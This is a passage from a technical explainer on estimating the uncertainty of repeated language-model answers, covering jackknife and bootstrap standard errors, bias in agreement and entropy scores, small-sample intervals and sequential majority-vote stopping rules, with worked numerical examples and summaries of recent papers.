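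For the share of 7s, deleting one of the seven 7s leaves 6/9, or 0.667, and deleting one of the other three answers leaves 7/9, or 0.778. The ten shares average 0.70, and their squared differences from that average add up to 0.0259. Multiplying this sum by 9/10 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.153.

The bootstrap gave 0.145. For a share or a mean, the jackknife's estimate is always larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, because the jackknife divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance. This factor is 1.05 for ten answers and 1.12 for five. The difference rarely matters compared with the other problems of having so few answers.

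Quenouille's original purpose was to estimate bias, and the jackknife still does that:

$$\widehat{bias}_{jack} = (n-1)\left(\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}-\hat\theta\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the value from all the answers. If a statistic is biased with $n$ answers, it should be slightly more biased with $n-1$, so we can estimate the bias from the size of the change. For the share of 7s the estimated bias is zero, which is correct because a sample share is unbiased. The plug-in estimate of entropy, however, tends to be too low. Deleting a 7 raises the entropy of the bird answers from 0.802 to 0.849, deleting an 8 lowers it to 0.684, and deleting the only 6 lowers it to 0.530. The average over all ten deletions is 0.784, so the estimated bias is 9 × (0.784 − 0.802), or −0.162, and the corrected entropy is 0.964. The bootstrap estimates bias by subtracting the original value from the average over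 resamples. That average is 0.686, so the estimated bias is −0.116 and the corrected entropy is 0.918.

The two methods also disagree more about the standard error of entropy than about the others:

| Statistic | Value | Bootstrap standard error | Jackknife standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering 7 | 0.700 | 0.145 | 0.153 |
| Mean | 7.1 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| Entropy | 0.802 | 0.243 | 0.320 |

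Most of the gap for entropy comes from the single 6. Deleting it removes a whole category of answer and accounts for 57% of the jackknife's sum of squares. It's hard to say which figure is better. The bootstrap's 0.243 would be exactly right if the model's true probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but we don't know that they are. By either estimate, an entropy of 0.8 from ten answers is uncertain by about a third of its value.

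### Why leave-one-out means look too precise

The jackknife formula sums the squared distances without averaging them and multiplies the sum by $(n-1)/n$. Both details are easy to overlook, and someone who deletes each answer in turn and takes the ordinary standard deviation of the results will get a number that is far too small.

For a mean, the size of the mistake follows from a little algebra. If $x_i$ is answer $i$, the mean of the other answers is

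$$\bar x_{(i)} = \frac{n\bar x - x_i}{n-1}$$

Subtracting $\bar x$ from both sides gives

$$\bar x_{(i)}-\bar x = \frac{\bar x - x_i}{n-1}$$

So each leave-one-out mean is $n-1$ times closer to the overall mean than the deleted answer is. If the answers have standard deviation $s$, the leave-one-out means have standard deviation $s/(n-1)$. This is smaller than the standard error of the mean, $s/\sqrt n$, by a factor of $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which the jackknife formula corrects for.

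In the bird example, the leave-one-out mean is 7.111 without a 7, 7.000 without an 8 and 7.222 without the 6. The standard deviation of these ten means is 0.568/9, or 0.063, while the standard error of the full mean is 0.568/√10, or 0.180. Using the first as the standard error makes it too small by a factor of 2.8 for ten answers, and the factor grows with more data, to 9.9 for a hundred.

The spread of the answers is still 0.568 birds, and neither number measures it. A user who mistakes the leave-one-out figure of 0.063 for that spread will think the model's counts are nine times steadier than they are. The 0.063 is useful as a measure of how much the mean depends on any single answer, but with enough answers it will be tiny for almost any model, including one that guesses.

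### What "leave-one-out bootstrapping" of answers could mean

The phrase "leave-one-out bootstrapping" has no standard meaning when applied to a model's answers. It could describe at least three procedures, which estimate different things.

| Procedure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Jackknife: delete each answer in turn | Bias and standard error of a score |
| Efron's leave-one-out bootstrap: compare each answer with votes from resamples that omit it | Chance that a new answer disagrees with the winner of a vote |
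| Subsets: draw fewer answers from a stored pool | How a score or a vote would behave with fewer runs |

Even "leave-one-out" alone can refer to deleting whole tests, as in the self-consistency analysis in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026). The paper combines twelve consistency tests into one score and relates that score to how vulnerable models are to mistakes when deployed. It then drops each test in turn and refits the relationship. The association stayed positive and statistically significant every time, with standard errors that allowed for similar results within a concept, although some tests contributed more than others. This is a sensible check on whether the result depends on a single test, but it doesn't give a standard error for a model's answer to a question.

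Efron proposed the true leave-one-out bootstrap in 1983 for a different problem, estimating how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new cases. Testing a classifier on its own training data makes it look too good. His solution was to train it on many resamples and to test it on each observation using only the resamples that don't contain that observation. He and Tibshirani refined the method in 1997. Repeated answers to one question involve no training, but a vote can take the classifier's place:

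$$\widehat{D}_{loo} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{b\in C_i}\mathbb{1}\left(a_i \neq \hat a^{*b}\right)$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of resamples that omit answer $i$, and $\hat a^{*b}$ is the majority answer in resample $b$. Omitting answer $i$ matters because including it would make the majority answer more likely to match it.

With ten answers, a resample omits any given one with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so about 349 of every 1,000 resamples can be used to test each answer. If a coin toss settles ties, an omitted 7 disagrees with the winning answer in 6.2% of the resamples that omit it, an omitted 8 in 99.6%, and the omitted 6 in all of them. The average over the ten answers is 0.342. If the other nine original answers vote instead, the average is 0.30, because 7 wins whichever answer is left out. The bootstrap figure is higher because its votes are noisier. A resample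 that omits one answer contains, on average, only 6.2 of the other nine, and repeats fill the remaining places. Efron's 1983 correction for this upward bias gives the bootstrap figure a weight of 0.632 and the other figure a weight of 0.368, for a result of 0.327.

This procedure estimates the chance that another run would disagree with the majority. The estimate is a measure of spread, close to one minus the agreement score, and not a standard error. It is also not an error rate in Efron's sense, because Efron compared his classifiers' predictions with known correct labels, while this procedure uses the model's own answers as the labels. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs therefore scores zero, the best possible score.

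Drawing subsets from a pool is probably the most common of the three procedures in work on language models. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) lists several earlier papers that estimate the accuracy of a majority vote this way. A researcher stores many answers per question, draws smaller sets without replacement, and averages the accuracy of their votes. This estimates how accurate a vote among five or nine answers would be without running the model again for each size. For example, there are 252 ways to draw five of the ten bird answers. The answer 7 wins outright in 231 of these sets and ties with the answer 8 in the other 21, so it wins 95.8% of the time with random tie-breaking.

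The stored pool has to contain the answers themselves. If it records only whether each answer was right, it may not be possible to tell which answer wins the vote. Suppose four of ten answers are right. If the six wrong answers are identical, the wrong answer wins a vote of all ten, but if they all differ, the right answer wins. *Which Answers Agree?* derives the tightest possible limits on a vote's accuracy in such cases. It also shows that limits on the change in accuracy between two vote sizes should be calculated jointly, because the arrangement of wrong answers that is worst for one size may not be worst for the other. For a change from 9 to 17 votes, the joint calculation narrowed the range by a median of 77.7% on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult exam questions.

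*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) used stored responses to Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, to test whether voting among answers from several models beats voting among answers from the best one. It compared votes of one, three, five, seven and nine answers. On the test set, the mixed vote did better with five or more answers. With nine, however, the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.013 to +0.035, so the advantage could easily be noise.

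The spread of scores over subsets is not a standard error either, for the same reason as before. Subsets from one pool share answers, and the larger they are, the more they share. For a mean, the variance over all subsets of size $m$ is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{n-m}{m}$$

Multiplying the variance of the subset means by $m/(n-m)$ gives the squared standard error, $s^2/n$. For subsets of nine out of ten answers, the factor is nine, as in the jackknife. For subsets of five, the factor is one, so no correction is necessary, but the result is still the standard error for all ten answers, not for five. The share of 7s has a standard deviation of 0.153 over the 252 subsets of five, whereas five fresh answers from a model with a true share of 0.7 would give a standard error of 0.205.

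Many papers compute bootstrap intervals without resampling answers. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) takes a majority vote over five answers per question but resamples the images and questions, while *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) resamples questions and keeps all of each question's responses together. These intervals describe how results would vary with a different set of questions, so they can't give the precision of the score for any single question.

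### Resampling adds no information about the model

Every resample consists of answers that the model has already given, so the counts of 7, 2 and 1 determine the bootstrap results for the bird question, apart from simulation noise. Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to 100,000 would reduce that noise, but the standard error would stay at about 0.145. Ten more runs of the model would reduce it to about 0.10 if the share stayed at 0.7.

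For the same reason, resampling can't produce an answer that the model hasn't given yet. If the model's answer is "9" in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that "9" will be missing from the first ten answers, and therefore from every resample of them. This is also why the bootstrap estimate of error is zero when every answer agrees, however few there are.

What resampling does provide is an estimate of how much to trust a score. For simple statistics, a formula gives the same estimate with less work. Each draw in a resample is a 7 with probability $\hat p$, the observed share, so the number of 7s follows a binomial distribution. The bootstrap standard error, with unlimited resamples, is therefore

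$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{10}} = 0.145$$

The jackknife gives the same expression with $n-1$ in place of $n$, which comes to 0.153. For a mean, the jackknife reproduces $s/\sqrt n$ exactly. Bootstrapping the share of one named answer, or the average of some numbers, uses thousands of random draws to approximate a one-line calculation.

Entropy has an approximate formula as well:

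$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_k \hat p_k(\ln \hat p_k)^2-\hat H^2\right)}$$

In the bird example, the formula gives 0.222, a little below the bootstrap's 0.243. It assumes that entropy changes in proportion to small changes in the shares, which is a poor approximation when one answer has appeared only once. It also fails when all the observed answers appeared equally often, because it then gives zero.

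*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) uses formulas to decide how to split a fixed budget of model calls between more questions and more runs per question. For questions with two possible answers, it defines a model's inconsistency as the probability of the less likely answer, which is 0.4 for the model that answers Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. It then bounds the error in estimating the average inconsistency over many questions. Under these bounds, the best design makes the number of questions and the number of runs per question each proportional to the square root of the budget, so a budget four times as large doubles both. Resampling can't easily guide this choice before an experiment, because it requires data that has already been collected.

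Resampling is useful when a statistic has no reliable formula for its uncertainty, as can happen with the gap between the two most common answers, a median, or a score computed in several steps. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses the bootstrap to test whether models' numerical judgments, collected several times per query, fit a single utility function (a scale that gives each outcome one value). Even a perfectly consistent model would fit imperfectly, because its responses vary from run to run. The bootstrap therefore creates synthetic datasets that fit a single utility function apart from this random variation, then refits the function to each one to estimate how much misfit to expect from chance. The method doesn't assume that responses follow a normal distribution, and unlike a textbook formula with one common variance, it lets the amount of noise differ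 between queries.

Where practical, drawing a fresh set of answers still gives better evidence than resampling. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) drew a second set of ten answers from four vision-language models, on questions about photographs from the VizWiz dataset. It then measured how similarly the uncertainty scores ranked the questions each time, using a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order. Within a single source of uncertainty, the lowest correlations were 0.52 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.64 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.71 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score that performed best on one type of question changed between draws.

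These are the lowest values, so most scores were more stable. Low correlations can also arise when the questions differ little in uncertainty, because small errors can then reorder them. Still, ten answers per question were too few to determine which of several similar scores was best. Bootstrapping the first ten answers could have indicated this without more runs, though it couldn't have predicted the second set of scores.

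### Bootstrapping replicated answers in Inv-Entropy

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) resamples answers, but not to estimate a standard error. It first paraphrases a question nine times, which gives ten versions including the original. The model then answers each version five times, for a total of fifty answers. The idea is that a model that has learned the answer should respond similarly to every version.

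To score one set of ten answers, one per version, the method imagines a random walk with two steps. The walk starts at version $i$ and moves to another version (or stays put) with a probability proportional to the similarity of their answers. It then moves again with a probability proportional to the similarity of the questions. Writing $P(x_i \mid y_i)$ for the chance of ending back at version $i$, the score is

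$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_i P(x_i \mid y_i)\ln P(x_i \mid y_i)$$

High values are supposed to indicate that similar questions led to different answers, or that different questions led to similar ones.

The score uses only one answer per version, but each version has five. The program therefore picks one of the five at random for every version, computes the score, and puts the answers back. It does this 30 times and reports the average score. Song and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and it does draw with replacement, but each draw contains only one answer per version. There are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible combinations, and the average of the 30 draws approximates the average score over all of them.

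Song and colleagues varied the number of draws with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now obsolete. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last row gives the expected share of the fifty stored answers that are drawn at least once, calculated from the one-in-five chance of picking each answer.

| Number of draws | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
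| AUROC, TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| AUROC, MMLU | 0.604 | 0.762 | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.789 |
| Stored answers used | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% | 100% |

Song and colleagues note that the improvement nearly stops after ten draws. The last row suggests a reason, since a single draw leaves out four fifths of the model's answers, while ten draws include almost all of them. So most of the benefit probably comes from using more of the answers, and very little from the resampling itself. Once the draws have covered the stored answers, further draws only reduce simulation noise.

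Collecting more answers per version also helped slightly. In a separate comparison that used a different measure of similarity, going from two answers per version to six raised AUROC from 0.812 to 0.820 on TriviaQA and from 0.794 to 0.806 on SciQ, a set of science questions. This takes three times as many calls to the model. The evidence for a real improvement is weak, because the reported standard deviations, 0.042 to 0.044, are several times larger than the gains. If both settings used the same questions, the standard deviations somewhat overstate the uncertainty about the gains, since easy and hard questions would affect both settings alike.

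The standard deviation of the 30 scores would not be a standard error for the final average. Each score comes from ten answers, whereas the average draws on nearly all fifty, so the average should vary less than any single score. A proper standard error would require resampling five answers with replacement for every version, recomputing the whole average, and repeating this many times. Song and colleagues use an ordinary bootstrap elsewhere. The standard deviations in their results come from 40 resamples and describe the precision of measures such as AUROC across the dataset.

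### A jackknife that checks a bootstrap

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses the bootstrap together with the jackknife, which measures the bootstrap's simulation error. Li, Ma and Wang asked whether a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally while writing, help to identify wrong answers when a detector already has everything visible from outside, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They measured the increase in AUROC when the detector also receives the hidden states.

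For Qwen2.5-7B on 1,750 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.849, a gain of 0.029. Li and colleagues drew 20,000 bootstrap samples of questions and used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gain, 0.019 and 0.039, as a confidence interval. In a second task, the model had to recall identifiers for security weaknesses and attack techniques. Each prompt in that task had several responses, and they resampled whole prompts with all their responses. They never resampled the repeated answers to a question to see how precisely the agreement features were measured.

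A different set of 20,000 random samples would have given slightly different percentiles. Li and colleagues therefore ran the bootstrap in 20 batches of 1,000, left out one batch at a time, and computed the ends of the interval from the remaining 19,000 samples. The jackknife formula, with $n = 20$ batches, converts the variation among the 20 results into a standard error. The formula scales this variation up because the plain standard deviation of the 20 results would have been too small by a factor of about 4.2.

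Deleting batches also works better than deleting single bootstrap samples. A percentile depends on only one or two values in the sorted list, so removing one sample out of 20,000 hardly moves it, and the delete-one jackknife is unreliable for percentiles. Removing 1,000 samples at once shifts the list enough to give a usable estimate.

The standard errors of the interval ends ranged from 0.0000076 to 0.00042 across the main and comparison runs with Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for the multiple-choice result was 0.0200 wide, with a simulation range of 0.0197 to 0.0203. Li and colleagues had decided in advance to call any interval wider than 0.04 too imprecise, and the check confirmed that simulation error had not put any interval on the wrong side of that limit. The widest interval, at 0.0597, came from a comparison that left token probabilities and agreement out of the detector, and its simulation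 range of 0.0588 to 0.0606 was well above the limit. More bootstrap samples would not have made that interval acceptable, because nearly all of its width came from having only 1,750 questions.

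## Small samples, unanimous answers and ties

The bootstrap and the jackknife work reasonably well on the bird answers, which are neither unanimous nor close to a tie. Real sets of five or ten answers are often unanimous or nearly tied. The same procedures can then give a standard error of zero, or an estimate that a single different answer would completely change. Small samples also make agreement scores too high and entropies too low on average.

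### Ten identical answers

Suppose the model had answered "7" in all ten runs. Every resample then consists of ten 7s, so the bootstrap standard error is zero and the percentile interval for the share of 7s runs from 1.0 to 1.0. Deleting any one answer leaves the share at 1.0, so the jackknife standard error is zero too. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model would never give another answer.

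Ten runs can't establish that. If the model gives some other answer with probability $q$, all ten runs miss it with probability $(1-q)^{10}$. This probability drops to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} = 0.259$$

If ten samples all give the same answer, the chance of a different answer could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. With five identical answers, the bound is 45%. It takes 59 identical answers to get the bound below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

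Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe the same problem for benchmark scores in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. When a model gets every question right, the textbook interval based on the central limit theorem (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) also shrinks to zero width. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The textbook and bootstrap intervals both contained it too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time.

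Coverage can be much worse with ten answers. If a model's true share of 7s is 0.9, all ten runs agree 35% of the time, and the bootstrap interval then excludes the true value. Overall, the nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 65% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, which work equally well for the share of runs that give a particular answer. One is the Wilson interval:

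$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The terms in $z^2$ pull the centre towards one half and keep the width above zero. The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every true share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and after $s$ matching answers in $n$ runs the updated distribution is Beta$(1+s,\,1+n-s)$. The interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

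| Interval for the share of 7s | Ten 7s out of ten | Seven 7s out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap percentile | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| Beta | 0.715 to 0.998 | 0.39 to 0.89 |

When seven of ten answers are 7, both alternative intervals also exclude a share of 1.00, which is impossible because the other three answers differ. With ten runs and a true share of 0.9, the Wilson interval contains the true share 93% of the time.

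The Beta interval depends on its starting assumption about the share of samples that would give the same answer. If a model is nearly unanimous on most questions of some type, ten identical answers to another question of that type probably mean that the share is very close to 1, and a uniform starting assumption is too pessimistic. But using a different assumption requires data from those other questions.

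### An even split

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney five times and Canberra five times. If we delete one Sydney, Canberra leads 5 to 4 among the other nine answers. If we delete one Canberra, Sydney leads 5 to 4. Every answer therefore differs from the majority of the others, and the estimated chance of disagreement is 100%. If the model really gives each city half the time, the true chance that a new answer differs from the winner of any earlier vote is 50%.

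Efron's leave-one-out bootstrap gives about 63%. A resample that omits a particular Sydney consists of ten draws from four Sydneys and five Canberras. Canberra wins 51.9% of these resamples and ties another 23.1%, so with a coin toss for ties it wins 63.4%. The same figure applies to an omitted Canberra. Other splits between two answers give less extreme results:

| Split | One minus agreement | Delete one answer | Leave-one-out bootstrap |
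|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6–4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 7–3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The delete-one estimate is unbiased for a model with a true 50/50 split. Over many repeats of the ten runs, the model splits 5–5 about 25% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%, and the other splits give estimates of 40% or less. These estimates average exactly 50% because each deleted answer is independent of the vote among the other nine. The leave-one-out bootstrap also averages 50% for this model, for the same reason.

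An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single set of ten answers. Changing one answer turns a 5–5 split into a 6–4 split, which lowers the delete-one estimate from 100% to 40% but the bootstrap estimate only from 63% to 56%. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) describe bootstrap estimates of prediction error as smoothed versions of cross-validation, which includes testing on one deleted case at a time. The bootstrap estimate is smoother because it averages over many different votes, some of which are not close.

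### Why the jackknife fails for the majority answer

The jackknife standard error has a similar problem. Score the majority answer as 1 if Sydney wins and 0 if Canberra wins. With a 5–5 split, five deletions give 1 and the other five give 0, and the jackknife formula gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{10}\times 10\times 0.25} = 1.5$$

A quantity that is always 0 or 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, but its jackknife standard error can exceed that limit when the answers split evenly. The excess grows with more data, and with a hundred evenly split answers the standard error is about 5. With a 6–4 split, no single deletion changes the winner, so the standard error is zero.

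Deleting one answer changes a statistic much less than random variation between experiments does, so the jackknife has to scale up the changes it observes. This works if the statistic changes roughly in proportion to the shares. Means and shares do so exactly, and entropy does so approximately. The winner of a vote changes only when the vote reaches a tie, so deleting one answer has either no effect or the whole effect, and scaling up gives the wrong result in both cases.

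A bootstrap resample changes the sample more than deleting one answer does, and the change is about the size of the real variation. In the bird example, 7 still wins whichever answer is deleted, but another answer wins 3.9% of resamples. Sydney wins 73% of resamples for a 6–4 split and half for a 5–5 split. These percentages are rough because they treat the observed shares as the true ones, but they are much more useful than a standard error of zero or 1.5.

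The agreement score changes direction at a tie without jumping, and that change is enough to make the jackknife fail. Deleting any one answer from a 5–5 split leaves an agreement score of 5/9, or 0.556. All ten values are the same, so the jackknife standard error is zero, compared with 0.099 from the bootstrap. The jackknife's estimate of bias is 9 × (0.556 − 0.5), or 0.5, so the "corrected" agreement score is zero. No real set of answers can have that score, which is equivalent to the 100% disagreement described earlier.

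### Agreement scores are too high on average

A model that answers yes or no at random has a true agreement of 0.5, but its average agreement score over ten runs is 0.62. The score is the share of runs that give the more common answer, so a chance imbalance in either direction raises it.

Robert Nowak proves in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* that with two possible answers, this bias always has the same direction. Let $p \le 1/2$ be the probability of the less likely answer, and let $k$ be the number of times it appears in $n$ independent runs. The true chance that a run disagrees with the more likely answer is $p$. The estimate is the share of runs that gave the less frequent answer, $\min(k, n-k)/n$.

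If the less likely answer loses the vote or ties, this estimate is simply $k/n$. If it wins by luck, the estimate is $(n-k)/n$, which is lower than $k/n$ by $(2k-n)/n$. Since $k/n$ averages $p$, the shortfall for even $n$ is

$$p - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\min(k,n-k)}{n}\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=n/2+1}^{n}(2k-n)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the estimated disagreement is too low on average, and the agreement score is too high by the same amount. The sum is largest at $p = 1/2$, where the less likely answer wins most often. To evaluate it there, Nowak splits it into two parts. The part with $2k$ contributes 1/2 after division by $n$. The part with $n$ contributes minus the probability that $k$ exceeds $n/2$, which is one half less half the probability of an exact tie. What remains is half the probability of a tie:

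$$\frac12\binom{n}{n/2}2^{-n} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

The last step uses Stirling's approximation for factorials. For ten runs, the left side is 0.123 and the bound is 0.126, so the bound is nearly exact in the worst case.

The bias decreases slowly with more runs. The random yes-or-no model has an average agreement score of 0.69 with five runs, 0.59 with 20 and 0.54 with 100, so agreement scores from different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. The bias shrinks quickly as the true split becomes less even. With ten runs, a true agreement of 0.6 gives an average score of 0.647, 0.7 gives 0.712, and at 0.9 the bias is negligible.

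The overestimate grows with the number of possible answers, because chance can favour any of them. A model that picks at random from four multiple-choice options has a true agreement of 0.25, but the agreement measured from ten runs averages 0.42. Nowak notes that the analysis extends to several answers, though the constants differ.

The Wilson and Beta intervals don't correct for this bias, because they are designed for an answer chosen before looking at the data. This makes almost no difference when the answers are unanimous, but the intervals are somewhat too high when the vote is close. Pair agreement doesn't have this bias, because it is calculated without choosing a most common answer.

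A single score can also be off by more than the average bias. The random yes-or-no model gets an agreement score of 0.7 or higher in 34% of sets of ten runs, so a score of 0.7 from ten runs on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence that a model has any preference.

### Plug-in entropy is too low

Plug-in entropy also underestimates uncertainty on average. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, explain this with Jensen's inequality. The observed shares are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them (its graph bends downwards), so the average entropy across samples is lower than the entropy of the true shares. In the yes-or-no example, the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, the highest possible value for two answers. Any imbalance in the sample lowers the estimate, so the plug-in estimate from ten runs averages 0.640.

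Answers that the model hasn't given yet also contribute nothing to the estimate. McCabe and colleagues show how easily this happens using a Zipf distribution, where the second most common answer is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. Even with only five possible answers, the rarest should appear less than once, on average, in ten runs.

The simplest correction, named after George Miller and William Madow, adds a fixed amount for each possible answer after the first:

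$$\hat H_{MM} = \hat H + \frac{K-1}{2n}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers. For the yes-or-no model it adds 0.05 and raises the average estimate to 0.690, which is almost exactly right. For open-ended questions nobody knows $K$, so the usual substitute is the number of distinct answers observed, which is too low if any are missing. The bird example has three, so the correction adds 2/20 and raises the entropy from 0.802 to 0.902 nats. The jackknife, as calculated earlier, raises it to 0.964.

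Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen developed another correction for ecologists, who need to estimate the diversity of species when some have escaped notice. It begins by estimating how much probability the observed answers cover:

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. If many answers appeared only once, there are probably others that didn't appear at all. The method then shrinks the observed shares by $\hat C$ and divides each term of the entropy by the chance that such an answer would appear in the sample:

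$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_k \frac{\hat C\hat p_k \ln(\hat C\hat p_k)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_k)^n}$$

The division gives extra weight to rare answers to account for equally rare ones that the sample missed. In the bird example, only the answer 6 appeared once, so $\hat C$ is 0.9 and the shares become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. The corrected entropy is 1.004.

| Method | Entropy of the bird answers (nats) |
|---|---|
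| Plug-in | 0.802 |
| Miller–Madow | 0.902 |
| Jackknife | 0.964 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.004 |

The corrections differ by at most 0.10, which is less than half the bootstrap standard error of 0.243. So for a single question, the choice of correction matters less than the noise from having only ten answers. The choice matters more in an average over many questions, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

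When the answers are unanimous, Miller–Madow, the jackknife and Chao–Shen all give an entropy of zero. When all ten answers differ, the plug-in estimate is 2.30 and the jackknife gives 3.25, which is equivalent to an even choice among 26 answers. Chao–Shen fails because $\hat C$ is zero. Arora and colleagues avoid this by counting one fewer answer as having appeared only once, which gives 4.82, equivalent to an even choice among 123 answers. Ten different answers don't contain enough information to choose between these estimates.

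### Do the corrections help on real answers?

McCabe and colleagues tested this with semantic entropy, using five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. The true entropy is unknown, so they took the semantic entropy of 100 answers as a reference and measured how much estimates from ten answers differed from it.

They also proposed a hybrid of two ways to estimate the total number of groups, including those not yet seen. One multiplies the observed number of groups by $n/(n-f_1)$. The other uses the entailment model's probabilities directly, so that two answers with a borderline match count as between one and two groups. The hybrid takes the larger estimate (or the second, if all the answers differ) and uses it to adjust the Chao–Shen formula. In the bird example, the first method gives 3.33 groups. If the entailment model gives every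 pair a probability of 0 or 1, the second gives 3, and the hybrid entropy is 1.004, the same as the Chao–Shen estimate.

The table shows the mean squared error of each method, averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

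The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every dataset. On average, it cut the plug-in error by about half, and Chao–Shen cut it by about a third. The errors are still large. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the typical error (the square root of the reported error) is about 1.3 nats for the plug-in and about 0.9 for the hybrid, while the highest entropy possible with ten answers is 2.3.

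McCabe and colleagues computed their reference values using token probabilities, and they note that this version of semantic entropy underestimates in the same way as the plug-in version. The effect should be much smaller with 100 answers, but the true errors of the plug-in method are probably somewhat larger than the table shows. The experiment also took the groups as given, so it did not measure grouping errors.

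A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better, since a correction can leave the order of the questions unchanged. In a ranking of eleven methods for detecting incorrect answers, the hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth, while the plug-in and Chao–Shen versions both came between seventh and eleventh. The hybrid estimate of the number of groups came between first and fourth. So the hybrid improves detection, but some of the improvement may come from the entailment probabilities, which the other two entropy estimates ignore.

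*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* samples five answers at each step of a model's reasoning and checks whether entropy falls at every step. The paper reports that its result holds after the Miller–Madow correction. But five answers can form only seven patterns, from all the same to all different, and the correction does not change how those patterns rank by entropy if $K$ is the number of distinct answers observed. The correction could therefore hardly have changed the result if every step had five usable answers.

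### Sampling until the majority is secure

Instead of choosing the number of runs in advance, we can keep sampling until the majority answer is clear. This saves runs on easy questions. A fixed number also has to be quite large to guarantee the right winner. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, derive several upper bounds on the chance that a vote picks something other than the model's most likely answer. The simplest is

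$$(k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the true probabilities in the bird example are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound for ten runs is 57%, while the actual chance is about 4%. It takes 30 runs to get the bound below 5%. In practice $\delta$ is also unknown, which is another reason to decide during sampling.

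Checking after every answer makes a convincing lead more likely to appear by chance. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses a popular rule from Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) that has this weakness. If the two leading answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the rule treats the leader's true share of their combined votes as having a Beta$(v_1+1,\,v_2+1)$ distribution. It stops sampling when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, four identical answers are enough. A model that answers yes or no at random starts with four identical answers 12.5% of the time, and the rule stops within ten runs 22% of the time. The rule may still be a good way to save money, but a threshold of 0.95 doesn't limit its error rate to 5%.

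Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose a rule that does account for repeated checking, the Martingale Majority Certificate. It works like a series of bets. Before each run, the program bets that the current leader will come up rather than the runner-up. If the leader is really no more likely than the runner-up, the bets don't make money on average. Jean Ville proved that the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. So if the money reaches 20 times its starting value, the leader is probably more likely than the runner-up. The program can check this after every run without raising the error rate.

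With a uniform prior on the leader's chance of winning each bet, between one half and 1, the money after $s$ wins and $f$ losses is

$$e = 2^{s+f+1}\int_{1/2}^{1}\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}\,d\theta$$

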